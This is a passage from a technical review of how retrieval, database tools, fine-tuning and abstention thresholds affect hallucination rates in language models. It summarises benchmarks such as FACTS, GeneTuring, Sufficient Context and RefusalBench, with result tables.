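Search seems to remove most of these errors when the question has a short, published answer. Haas and colleagues report, without giving a breakdown, that models with tools get nearly everything right on SimpleQA Verified. A test of gpt-5.4 by do Rosario and colleagues also suggests this.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gave 15 models 2,104 questions to answer from memory and 1,884 others to answer with a web search tool, which was the same for every model. The table shows five of the models. It counts as wrong every response that was neither right nor a refusal, including a few responses to the questions without search that the grader could not judge.

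| Model | No search: right | Wrong | Declined | With search: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 22% | 1% | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 55% | 14% | 73% | 10% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 16% | 68% | 68% | 10% | 23% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 16% | 70% | 14% | 67% | 12% | 21% |

All 15 models gave a smaller share of wrong answers on the search questions. The share of refusals rose for seven models and fell for eight. GPT-5 mini declined far less often with search and still made fewer mistakes. These results show no sign of refusals turning into confident errors the way they did in the invented example of 100 entities.

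The two halves of the table use different questions, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of search. Cheng and colleagues chose difficult questions for both. They kept questions for the memory test only if five openly available models had all failed them, and dropped questions from the search test if Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer them without searching. Many of the search questions also require several steps. One asks for the month in which the European Medicines Agency granted a particular status to a drug identified only by its database number. Easier questions are therefore unlikely to explain the better results with search, but the true effect could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

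Cheng and colleagues compare scores with and without search on the same items for one group of questions. These were simple questions about obscure entities, with the name replaced by a description, as "John Lennon" might become "Yoko Ono's spouse". Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it. The gain is much smaller than in tests where the question names the entity and a single document contains the fact, probably because the model first has to work out who the question is about.

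Those Gemini models are out of date, and Gemini 3 Pro has since reached 84% on the full search set. Even with search, models still make confident errors on questions with published answers. GPT-4.1 gave wrong answers to 32% of the search questions, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the most careful of the 15 models, to 8%. None of these benchmarks tests the newest models on the same questions with and without search.

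### Training the facts into the model

A developer can also teach the model facts by fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, instead of fetching them for each question. The model can then answer without a search, so it can't fetch the wrong record. But fine-tuning changes the weights that store the model's other knowledge, and recent experiments have found that this can make its answers about other entities wrong.

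Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained small Qwen and Llama models on 8,000 facts that each model already knew and 8,000 that it didn't. During training, they tested each model on other facts it knew, which were held out of training. The results for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, are typical. After learning the question format, it answered 93% of the held-out questions correctly, but this fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the researchers trained it only on facts it already knew, its accuracy stayed at 96%, so the new facts caused the drop.

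How much the model forgot depended heavily on the kind of name in the new facts. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, a model may make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced such names with random codes like "Loc_fcfb42", the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. If the model had run out of room for new facts, or if training on unfamiliar answers had taught it to guess, the codes should have caused forgetting too, so the result counts against both explanations. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model stores in a similar way.

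Names like Marrowby Instruments cause interference because they sound like those of many real companies. Training on company registration numbers instead might avoid this, but it would help only users who include the number in their question.

Kaplan and colleagues found that a technique called self-distillation prevents most of the damage. They first train the model briefly on facts it knows, then save a copy. As training continues with the new facts, they penalize the model for moving away from the copy's predictions:

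total loss = loss on the training answers + λ × difference from the saved copy's predictions

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. With this method, accuracy on the set-aside facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. Updating only the attention layers is simpler and also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones, so this method is useful for teaching a format but not for teaching facts about Marrowby.

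Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found even larger losses. They invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and degree subject, and taught a model about some of them through further pretraining. Then they fine-tuned it on questions and answers. When all the fine-tuning examples for one attribute, such as degree subject, were about people left out of the pretraining, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people it had learned about. It also became less accurate on questions about real entities from Wikidata. Even a small number of new facts did serious harm if the fine-tuning set had no examples of the same attribute for people the model had already learned about.

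The model also attended less to the person's name when producing the answer, and the losses were largest where attention fell most. Ferrando and colleagues saw a similar pattern with unknown names. Adding a few known facts at the end of training restored that attention and reversed much of the loss.

Dang and colleagues also trained models on written reasoning. In one example, a person studied dentistry, and dentistry belongs to medicine, so the person's field is medicine. When the people in one reasoning task were new to the model, its accuracy fell on that task and on others, including simple factual questions. The researchers scored only the final answers, so the results do not show how often the written steps contained invented facts.

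Fine-tuning may also fail to teach the facts in a usable form. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2, a model from 2023, on questions and answers about a software library. It did well on test questions that closely resembled the training examples, but it could not reliably recall or reason about the library's new function names. To write the answer key for some of these tests, the researchers relied on supplied text instead of fine-tuning. They put the relevant text in the original model's prompt and had it summarize each function.

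For a single obscure entity, putting a record in the prompt is usually safer than fine-tuning. A bad record can make the answers that use it wrong, but it leaves the model's other knowledge intact, and the user can read and correct it. Fine-tuning makes more sense when many questions depend on a stable body of facts and the developer can test whether training has harmed the model's other answers. The three studies do not show which method leads to fewer confident errors, because none of them tested the same facts with both methods and their main accuracy scores do not separate wrong answers from refusals.

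## Database lookups for gene identifiers and public statistics

In PopQA, a Wikipedia paragraph often contained the missing fact. Many other facts exist mainly as entries in specialised databases, such as which chromosome a gene is on or how many households in a county include someone over 65. Models have memorised few of these entries, and a web search may not find them, so researchers have connected models directly to the databases. For genes, this almost eliminated errors on some questions. It helped little on others, often because the software could not reach the right record. For public statistics, a model copied the retrieved figures almost perfectly, but about a quarter of the conclusions it drew from them were wrong or unsupported.

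### Names and numbers for genes

Most genes have several names. An international committee approves one official symbol for each human gene, such as TP53 for a gene that helps prevent cancer. Scientists also use aliases, such as p53, and two genes can share an alias. Databases also assign their own identifiers. TP53 is ENSG00000141510 in Ensembl, a European genome database, and 7157 in the gene database of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). The digits don't describe the gene, so a model can convert an identifier into a symbol only if it has memorised the pair or can look it up.

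Databases also assign identifiers, such as rs983419152, to single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), the places where people's DNA differs by a single letter. Many SNPs are rare variants that few papers or web pages mention.

Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, wrote 100 questions for each of 16 tasks. The tasks included converting identifiers, finding the official symbol for an alias and naming the chromosome that carries a gene or SNP. They put each question to ten model set-ups three times and graded all 48,000 answers by hand. The graders recorded separately when a model admitted it couldn't answer, so the share of answers that scored zero is a fair measure of confident errors.

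GPT-4o got 99% of the identifier conversions wrong without web access and 99% right with it. The model had almost never declined to answer without web access, so there were almost no refusals to turn into errors, and confident errors fell as accuracy rose. The researchers also used OpenAI's programming interface for one run and the ChatGPT website for the other, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change. Web access also cut errors substantially on aliases and gene locations.

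Web access made almost no difference on the two SNP tasks. GPT-4o named the wrong chromosome for nearly every SNP either way. Picking one of the 24 human chromosomes at random would be right about 4% of the time. Shang and colleagues took the correct answers from NCBI's public database, so the information was available but the search didn't reach it. Their own suggested explanation is that many SNPs are poorly documented or absent online.

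The models often declined to match a fragment of DNA to a chromosome or species. Gemini Advanced, for example, responded that a short sequence wasn't enough to identify the organism. The models rarely declined questions about gene identifiers, although they were just as unable to answer them. This suggests that their refusals depended on how difficult the type of task looked, and depended little on whether they had information about the particular gene.

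### Direct access to the databases

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023) showed in *GeneGPT* how a model could query NCBI on its own. NCBI's servers accept requests written as web addresses. One type of request searches a database for a term and returns the matching record's number, and another fetches a summary of that record. The researchers put worked examples of these requests in the prompt, followed by the question. Whenever the model wrote an address and then an arrow, a program paused the model, sent the request, pasted the result into the prompt and let it continue.

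On nine tasks from an earlier version of GeneTuring, GeneGPT averaged 0.83 out of 1, compared with 0.44 for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which searched the web. Bing scored close to zero on both SNP tasks, while GeneGPT was right almost every time. Jin and colleagues point out that search engines don't index this information, which explains the SNP results better than a lack of public data does. Bing did better at naming the genes linked to a disease, a topic many web pages discuss.

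Worked examples helped the model more than written documentation. It failed every task when given only the documentation for NCBI's tools, but a single example about a gene alias let it handle everything except matching DNA sequences, which uses a different NCBI tool.

Shang and colleagues built a similar system, SeqSnap, on GPT-4o. It sorts questions by type, sends the appropriate request to NCBI and has GPT-4o summarise the result. SeqSnap answered every SNP question correctly. Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues (2026) list SeqSnap's scores in *GeneGenie* alongside those of GeneGPT and their own system, which combines NCBI's tools with three downloaded collections of gene and protein records. The table shows six of the nine tasks for which all three systems have scores. GeneGPT's scores come from the earlier question set, so small differences between the columns mean little.

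| Task | GeneGPT | SeqSnap | GeneGenie with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembl identifier to symbol | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Alias to symbol | 84% | 26% | 67% |
| Gene to chromosome | 66% | 36% | 36% |
| SNP to chromosome | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| SNP to gene | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DNA fragment to human chromosome | 44% | 92% | 94% |

SeqSnap scored zero on the task where web access had raised GPT-4o's score to 99%. Its workflow includes requests for SNPs and DNA sequences but not for gene names, so GPT-4o probably answered the gene-name questions from memory. A user who knew only that SeqSnap was connected to NCBI would have no reason to trust those answers less than its answers about SNPs.

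Finding a gene's chromosome remained hard for all three systems. Jin and colleagues found that in most of GeneGPT's mistakes on aliases and locations, it had sent NCBI a correct request but the result didn't contain the answer. GenomAgent, a 2026 system that also queries two other gene databases, scored 96% on the same location questions. Missing records therefore seem to explain much of the problem, although GenomAgent differs from GeneGPT in other ways.

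Shang and colleagues took the correct answers for identifier conversion from a published file that lists gene symbols beside their Ensembl identifiers. A short program that read the same file would score 100% without a language model, but the model lets people ask in plain English.

To rank the ten set-ups, the researchers changed the score for a completely wrong answer from 0 to −1. Refusals and misunderstood questions scored 0, and right or partly right answers kept their positive scores. GPT-4o's identifier conversions would average about −0.98 without the web and 0.98 with it, and a model that always declined would score 0. SeqSnap came first overall, followed by GPT-4o with web access and then GeneGPT. The penalty is fairly mild, because a model gains by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure. Under do Rosario and colleagues' scoring, it would need to be more than 80% sure.

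### Newer models on the gene questions

Abdelsalam and colleagues put the 1,600 questions to six models, with and without the databases and tools. Without them, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 16% correctly. With them, the models scored between 60% and 72%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. These models are no longer the newest, but they are more recent than GPT-4o and still couldn't answer most of the questions from memory.

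The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit because answers had to match the reference exactly and only the runs with tools included format instructions. But two models that graded the answers for meaning also rated the runs with tools more than four points higher out of ten, on average. The study counts only correct answers, so it doesn't show how many of the others were refusals.

Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools scored 3% when asked whether a gene codes for a protein. This looks like a scoring fault, since guessing on a yes/no question should get about half right. Abdelsalam and colleagues blame ambiguous database entries and poor prompts. Another possible cause is a mismatch in answer format. The earlier GeneTuring answer key used "TRUE" and "NA" for this task, so Jin and colleagues had to convert "yes" and "no" answers before comparing them. Without that step, correct answers would be marked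 wrong.

Replacing the model in an existing system can also make it perform worse. OpenAI has retired the models behind GeneGPT, so Abedini, Shami and Silvello rebuilt two versions of it with GPT-4o-mini for *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026). One version's average score across the nine tasks fell from 0.78 to 0.67 because the new model often failed to write its requests in the expected format and got stuck in a loop. The other version's score rose from 0.54 to 0.78. Its remaining errors came mainly from information missing from NCBI and from results so long that the model lost track of the question. The researchers designed GenomAgent to fix these problems, and it averaged 0.93.

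All the GeneTuring lookups have a known answer, but many real database fields are blank. *SciHorizon-Gene* (Huang, Long and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that includes such cases. When the source databases have no value for some attribute of a gene, the correct response is "no right answer", and anything more specific counts as a hallucination. The benchmark also includes genes whose names begin with "LOC", a prefix for predicted genes that don't yet have a standard symbol and that scientists have barely studied. In preliminary tests, models often invented descriptions of genes with sparse records. Blank fields are more common in real lookups of obscure genes than in GeneTuring, so a tool's GeneTuring score may overstate how safe it is.

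### Checking statistics against a database

A question about a gene usually names the gene, but for a question about statistics, the software may have to work out which figures it needs. For example, answering "Is California the biggest economy in the world?" requires a comparison with countries, although the question doesn't mention any. Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues at Google (2024) worked on this problem in *Knowing When to Ask*, using Data Commons, the company's knowledge graph of public statistics from sources such as the United Nations and census offices. Their models are now outdated, but the researchers measured several sources of error separately.

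Their first method checks each number after the model writes it. They fine-tuned two Gemma models, with 7 billion and 27 billion parameters, on about 400 examples in which every statistic had a question attached. If the model writes that California had 39 million people in 2020, it also writes "what was the population of california in 2020?" A program splits that question into a statistic, a place and any ranking or comparison, and matches the statistic and place to identifiers in Data Commons. It fits the parts into a standard query, fetches the figure and shows it beside the model's number.

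The researchers tested this on 101 queries, nearly all about statistics. Among the numbers for which Data Commons returned a figure, the model's own number was right 5% of the time for the smaller model and 17% for the larger. The database figure was right about 58% of the time for both. For the larger model, the breakdown was as follows:

| | Database figure right | Database figure wrong |
|---|---|---|
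| Model's number right | 10% | 7% |
| Model's number wrong | 49% | 27% |

The published figures do not explain the remaining 7%. The database offered a correction for about half of the numbers, but in 7% of cases it gave a wrong figure where the model's was right. The model's number and the database's were both wrong in 27% of cases for the larger model and 33% for the smaller.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trace most of the wrong database figures to the step that interprets the model's question. This step often returned a related statistic when Data Commons lacked the exact one. That accounted for 21% of all figures with the larger model and 27% with the smaller. In another 7%, the model had written a question that didn't properly describe its own number. The returned figure can therefore be an accurate official statistic about something else.

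These percentages also leave out the numbers that the system couldn't check. The researchers report that only 23–24% of the models' questions got a figure back, though the counts in their tables imply 46% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger. When a question got no figure, the most common reason was that Data Commons didn't have the data.

People unconnected with the project preferred the answers with database figures to the original model's answers 62% of the time for the smaller model and 76% for the larger. Radhakrishnan and colleagues think this is partly because people like answers with statistics. This preference is worrying because about four in ten of the added figures are wrong, and each has a footnote citing an official source.

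### Correct figures and wrong conclusions

The researchers' other method fetches the data before the model answers. A fine-tuned Gemma 2 model turns the user's query into up to 25 simple questions, such as "What is the prevalence of asthma in California counties?" Data Commons returns a table for each question it can answer. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then writes the reply using the original query and all the tables, which average 38,000 tokens.

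Gemini copied figures from the tables with about 99% accuracy. It was much less reliable when it drew conclusions from them:

| | With the smaller question-writing model | With the larger one |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted figures that match the table | 99% of 210 | 99% of 190 |
| Conclusions that are correct | 72% of 82 | 76% of 123 |
| Conclusions that are wrong | 6% | 20% |
| Conclusions without support in the data | 22% | 4% |

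One wrong conclusion left out a country that belonged in a top five. In an unsupported one, the model inferred from a median age of 35 that there were many young professionals and families. The second is hallucinated reasoning from a correct figure. A fact-checker who compared only the numbers would miss it, just as they would miss the invented steel imports in a reply with the correct figure of 40 employees for Marrowby.

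Without the tables, Gemini gave statistics in only 9% of its replies. Of those 28 figures, 39% were right, which leaves about 17 wrong figures across 101 queries, compared with two or three when it had the tables. But the replies with tables contained 23 wrong or unsupported conclusions in one run and 29 in the other. Nobody counted such conclusions in the replies without tables, so it isn't clear whether the data reduced the total number of errors or gave the model more material to misinterpret. The 99% measures only whether a figure matched the table, not whether it was the right table for the question.

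Only 24% or 29% of the replies used figures from Data Commons, depending on which model wrote the questions sent to it. The other replies usually lacked these figures because those questions were incomplete or wrong, or because the database had no relevant data.

Newer systems still have difficulty retrieving the right figure. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) tests whether models can write formal database queries, which is harder than asking Data Commons a question in English. Even when the researchers supplied the correct tables, the models' queries returned the expected result for only 3–12% of the questions, or 6–16% under more lenient scoring. Choosing the right table can also be difficult. Regional statistics can have a separate table for each year because municipalities change, so software that picks the wrong year gets real figures for different places.

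### Errors with the facts in the prompt

Knowledge graphs are also useful for studying how a model uses retrieved facts, because a grader can check each fact separately. In *Federated knowledge retrieval elevates large language model performance on biomedical benchmarks*, Joy and Su (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 798 questions about which gene plays the most important part in how a drug treats a disease. They asked each question twice, once alone and once with sentences from a biomedical knowledge graph about genes linked to the drug or the disease. Accuracy rose from 70% to 79% for GPT-4o and from 51% to 76% for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

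The added facts nearly closed the gap between the two models, but both still got more than a fifth of the questions wrong, a far higher error rate than GPT-4o with web access had on identifier conversion. This may be partly because the graph can link several genes to a drug, so the model has to choose which one matters most. In a related test, where the models had to name a drug from a disease and a biological process, the added facts made little difference to overall accuracy.

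Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, checked the written reasoning as well as the answers. They tested three existing systems that retrieve facts from a knowledge graph and place them in the prompt, each on three sets of questions. Human annotators found hallucinations in about 30% of the responses on average.

One question was to name a business conference sponsored by PLS Inc. The retrieved facts listed PLS Inc as the sponsor of MarketMakers and gave MarketMakers the type "business conference". The model instead chose Dealmakers Expo, another event that PLS Inc sponsors, and explained that it "sounds like a business-focused event". It relied on the name, as it might have done without any context. A database query for events with that sponsor and type would have found MarketMakers without a language model.

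The 30% counts every response that the annotators found to contain at least one false or unsupported statement, so some of these responses may still have reached the right answer. The annotators also didn't check whether the retrieved facts were enough to answer the question, so the 30% is not the error rate for models that have every fact they need. Some of the hallucinations could be guesses that filled a gap in the retrieved facts. Preventing those would take better retrieval, whereas the PLS Inc case calls for a model that reads more carefully.

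Model size explains only part of the problem. The three systems averaged 61% accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B and 69% with Qwen3-235B, which has more than thirty times as many parameters. A model that large should make fewer reading mistakes, so many of the remaining errors probably come from missing facts or questions with disputed answers.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) reports that even when the prompt contains a complete chain of facts, models tend to attend to prominent or frequently seen facts and neglect others that matter. This is a plausible explanation for the PLS Inc error, but a link between attention and errors doesn't prove that one causes the other.

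Zhu and colleagues use the same kind of signal to detect hallucinations. Their tool, LUCID, measures the model's attention to each retrieved entity and relation as it writes its answer, and how closely each relation matches the question. A small neural network combines these measurements with the graph's structure to estimate the chance of a hallucination. In pairs of one hallucinated and one clean response, LUCID scored the hallucinated one higher 72–81% of the time, depending on the system and question set. It classified 66–79% of individual responses correctly, while calling every response clean would be right about 70% of the time on average.

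The tool is more useful for deciding which answers need a second attempt. When the researchers kept the small model's low-risk answers and sent only the risky ones to the large model, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of using the large model for everything, at roughly half the cost. The answers are still not safe to use unchecked, since the large model was itself wrong on about 30% of the questions.

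## Retrieved text that does not contain the answer

When a model with retrieved facts gives a wrong answer, it may have misread the facts, or the facts may never have contained the answer. Zhu and colleagues did not separate these cases when they counted hallucinations. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren, Zhang and colleagues separated them by sorting questions according to whether the retrieved text was enough to answer them. Large models mostly answered well when the text was sufficient, but otherwise they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Models newer than the 2024 ones tested still fill gaps in the text they are given, although a plain instruction can prevent much of this.

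### What counts as enough

Under this definition, the text supplied with a question is sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given that text. A plausible answer must be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace, and the text must give enough information to choose it over other answers.

Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in, and the text says only that he lives in Paris. The text is insufficient because he could live in Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, since no train runs from Texas to France. The definition therefore allows some background knowledge, and people can disagree about how much.

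A model may also combine facts from different parts of the text, but it must not invent a connection between them. For example, it can conclude that Bob was born in New York if the text says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born there, but not if the text says only that his mother was born there.

Text can be on the right topic but insufficient to answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question that asks which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the web's "404" error its name. A page about the usual causes of 404 errors is closely related but mentions no laboratory. Similarly, Marrowby's record is sufficient for a question about where the company is based but not for the question about steel tariffs.

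Earlier methods checked whether the text supported a known answer. Joren and colleagues' definition needs no known answer, so software can apply it to a new question from a user. It also counts a text as sufficient even if the answer in it is wrong. For example, if two people share a name, a text that answers the question for one of them is sufficient even when the official answer concerns the other. A record of a different company called Marrowby Instruments would pass the same test, so a sufficiency check doesn't detect when the wrong entity has been fetched.

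Joren and colleagues use a model, which they call an autorater, to apply the definition to large numbers of questions. They prompt it to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, answer each one, and then label the text sufficient or insufficient. They tested it on 115 difficult, hand-labelled cases from four question sets, including PopQA. In these cases, the text often mentioned the right entity without giving the necessary fact. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human labels in 93% of cases when the prompt included one worked example and in 87% when it didn't. Searching the text for the known answer matched the human labels in 81%.

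### Fewer refusals with retrieved text

The main tests used three sets of questions. The 452 questions from FreshQA have answers that can change over time, and they came with text from hand-picked web pages. Each of the 500 questions from Musique requires two to four linked facts and came with 20 snippets of text. The researchers retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each of the 500 questions from HotpotQA. The autorater classified the text as sufficient for 77% of the FreshQA questions but for less than half of those in the other two sets.

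All three of the large commercial models declined less often with retrieval:

| Model | Declined without retrieval | Declined with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where declining makes sense for a model that can't look up current facts. Fewer refusals are also what we would want when the retrieved text contains the answer, so these figures alone don't show whether retrieval helped. Joren and colleagues give the full counts for two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each cell shows the figure without retrieval, then with it:

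| Model and questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Musique | 3% → 20% | 21% → 27% | 76% → 54% |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 19% → 37% | 24% → 23% | 57% → 40% |
| Mistral, Musique | 7% → 29% | 64% → 59% | 30% → 12% |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 32% → 47% | 60% → 44% | 8% → 9% |

Llama's results on Musique resemble the invented example of 100 entities. With retrieval, it gave about 17 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so retrieval helped only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 2.8 times the benefit of a right one. Wrong answers fell in the other three rows.

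These totals mix questions that had sufficient text with questions that didn't. Rashtchian and Juan, who also worked on the original study, report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no text and to 66.1% of those with insufficient text. The second figure covers only some of the questions in the first, and those may have been harder, but that can't explain the whole difference. Even if all of Gemma's errors without text were on those questions, it would have got at most 45% of them wrong. Insufficient text therefore made Gemma confidently wrong more often.

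The 115 hand-labelled cases don't depend on the autorater. People judged the text sufficient in 63 of them and insufficient in 52.

| Model | Sufficient text: right | Wrong | Declined | Insufficient text: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 14% | 2% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13% | 5% | 23% | 15% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 3% | 11% | 10% | 37% | 54% |

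The models declined to answer far more often when the text was insufficient, which fits the evidence that their internal states reflect whether the answer is missing. Gemini and Claude still gave about four wrong answers for every right one in those cases. GPT-4o did better, but with only 52 cases, each answer changes a percentage by about two points.

### Right answers from insufficient text

On the three larger question sets, the commercial models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the autorater judged the text insufficient. Joren and colleagues think most of these correct answers came from parametric knowledge, meaning what the models had learned in training.

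They also found that, with the retrieved text, the models correctly answered some questions they had got wrong without any text. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, for example on yes/no questions. In other cases the text supplied one fact and the model recalled another. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The text listed the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model had to recall the role. Models also sometimes guessed what an ambiguous question meant, and the autorater sometimes made mistakes.

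Most of this would not help with an unfamiliar entity, because the model has no stored fact to add. The hand-labelled cases are probably a better guide, since the researchers chose difficult questions and drew some of them from PopQA. In those cases, the three models were right only 10–23% of the time when the text was insufficient. A model could still sometimes guess correctly. Whether a tariff would hurt Marrowby is close to a yes/no question, so a model could often get it right while inventing every step of its explanation.

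### Newer models

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models on questions with deliberately introduced flaws. The single-document test began with 100 questions that all the leading models in the study could answer from the supplied text. The researchers then had language models alter the question or the text, for example by removing a necessary fact or making the question ambiguous. Some changes were mild enough that a good model should still answer. Each tested model had to answer or give a code for its reason for declining.

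With one document, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, correctly refused 73% of the time. With several documents, it did so only 36% of the time, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47%. A refusal counted only if the model gave the right reason, so the models refused more often than these percentages. GPT-4o refused in all but 4% of the single-document cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning improved the results.

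Many real questions have several parts, and the retrieved text covers only some of them. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough. The text may answer the first two questions and contain no information about the third. Mohammadi wrote 30 cases like this and scored each part of the reply separately.

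When the prompt described the text only as reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the parts that the text didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Some of these claims may have been true, so these aren't error rates. When Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and point out any part it didn't cover, the rates fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. However, Llama also began to withhold answers to 7% of the parts that the text did cover.

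The instruction was less successful at stopping the models from overstating the text. If the material said that most programmes require a score of 6.5, a reply might say that the required score is 6.5. The original judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 itself, found an added or exaggerated claim in 2% of Claude's answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found such claims in 17% and 19% of the same answers. These rates are rough, because Mohammadi's own labels matched each judge's on only about 20 of 30 parts. They still show that a model can stay on the subject of the record and claim more than the record supports, for example by telling a customer that Marrowby makes only violins and cellos.

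Stricter instructions can also make a model overlook facts that are present. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts into condensed versions of Balzac's fiction, then asked four models questions about those facts and questions the text couldn't answer. In one prompt they asked for the most logical answer, and in the other they told the models to report missing information and not to make anything up.

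With the stricter prompt, GPT-5-mini's score on questions about missing information rose from 74% to 90%, but its score on facts stated in the text fell from 96% to 90%. With the longest text the model could accept, its score on stated facts fell from 89% to 72%. A model that refused every question would score 100% on missing information, so some of GPT-5-mini's improvement may have come from refusing too much. DeepSeek V3.2's score on missing information rose from 87% to 91%, and its score on stated facts fell by less than one point. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed on either measure.

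The loss at extreme lengths should matter little for a short record such as Marrowby's. But some products mostly ignore such instructions, as Google's retrieval product did in tests by do Rosario and colleagues. Anyone who relies on an instruction therefore needs to test it on the product they use, with records that lack the answer.

### Declining below a threshold

Joren and colleagues combine the autorater's label with the model's own confidence to decide whether to answer, a method they call selective generation. Refusing whenever the autorater labels the text insufficient would discard the right answers that models sometimes give anyway.

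The researchers first ask the model for its two most likely answers and a probability for each, and keep the more probable one. For models they can run themselves, they instead generate 20 answers and repeatedly ask the model whether they are correct. A smaller autorater called FLAMe then reads the retrieved text in chunks of up to 1,600 tokens. It labels the whole text sufficient if any chunk is, so it could miss an answer whose parts are in different chunks.

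A logistic regression, a simple statistical model for yes/no outcomes, turns these two signals into an estimate:

z = b + w₁ × confidence + w₂ × sufficiency

estimated chance that the answer is right = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Sufficiency is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 otherwise. The researchers fit b, w₁ and w₂ to questions with known answers. For a new question, the software gives the model's answer if the estimate reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise declines to answer.

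Suppose, with invented values, that b is −2, w₁ is 3, w₂ is 1.5 and the threshold is 0.65:

| Model's confidence | Text sufficient | Estimated chance of being right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Yes | 0.87 | Answer |
| 0.80 | No | 0.60 | Decline |
| 0.95 | No | 0.70 | Answer |

A higher threshold leaves more questions unanswered but should make the remaining answers more reliable. If the estimates are accurate, the best threshold for the earlier penalty of four points per wrong answer is 0.8. At that threshold, the software would give only the first answer in the table.

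Adding the sufficiency label to the model's confidence increased the share of correct answers among the questions it answered by about 2–10% in the best cases. On HotpotQA, the gain was more than 10% for Gemma when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right, and more than 5% for Gemini when it answered about 70% of them. For Gemma on Musique, the regression gave the label no weight, so there was no gain. Gemma got only 18% of those questions right, and its confidence alone already predicted most of its errors.

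The regression's weights depend on the training questions. If those questions are about famous subjects, a confident model may often be right even when the retrieved text is insufficient, so the regression will give its confidence more weight. Those weights could then accept too many wrong answers about companies like Marrowby, and a developer would need to refit them on questions about obscure companies.

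Joren and colleagues also tried fine-tuning Llama and Mistral to decline. In each set of 2,000 training examples, they changed 400 answers to "I don't know", choosing either random examples or ones with insufficient text. When they chose examples with insufficient text, both models declined less often than they had with retrieval and no fine-tuning, and wrong answers rose by 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model and question set.

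Part of the reason may be that 80% of the examples still taught the models to answer, including many where the text was insufficient. The researchers also kept the version of each trained model that gave the most correct answers, which favours versions that rarely decline. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against this training recipe than against fine-tuning in general.

Software can also search again when the retrieved text is insufficient. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes such a system. If a user asks for the specifications of a project's server, an ordinary search may find only a document with the server's ID. The newer system can use that ID to search another database. This would help if Marrowby's supplier list were in a separate file, but if nobody has published the list, the system still has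 to decline to answer.

### Measuring calibration

A threshold is useful only if the model's confidence says something about how often it is right. The usual measure of this is expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, usually ten groups that each span ten percentage points. They then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

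ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group/all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

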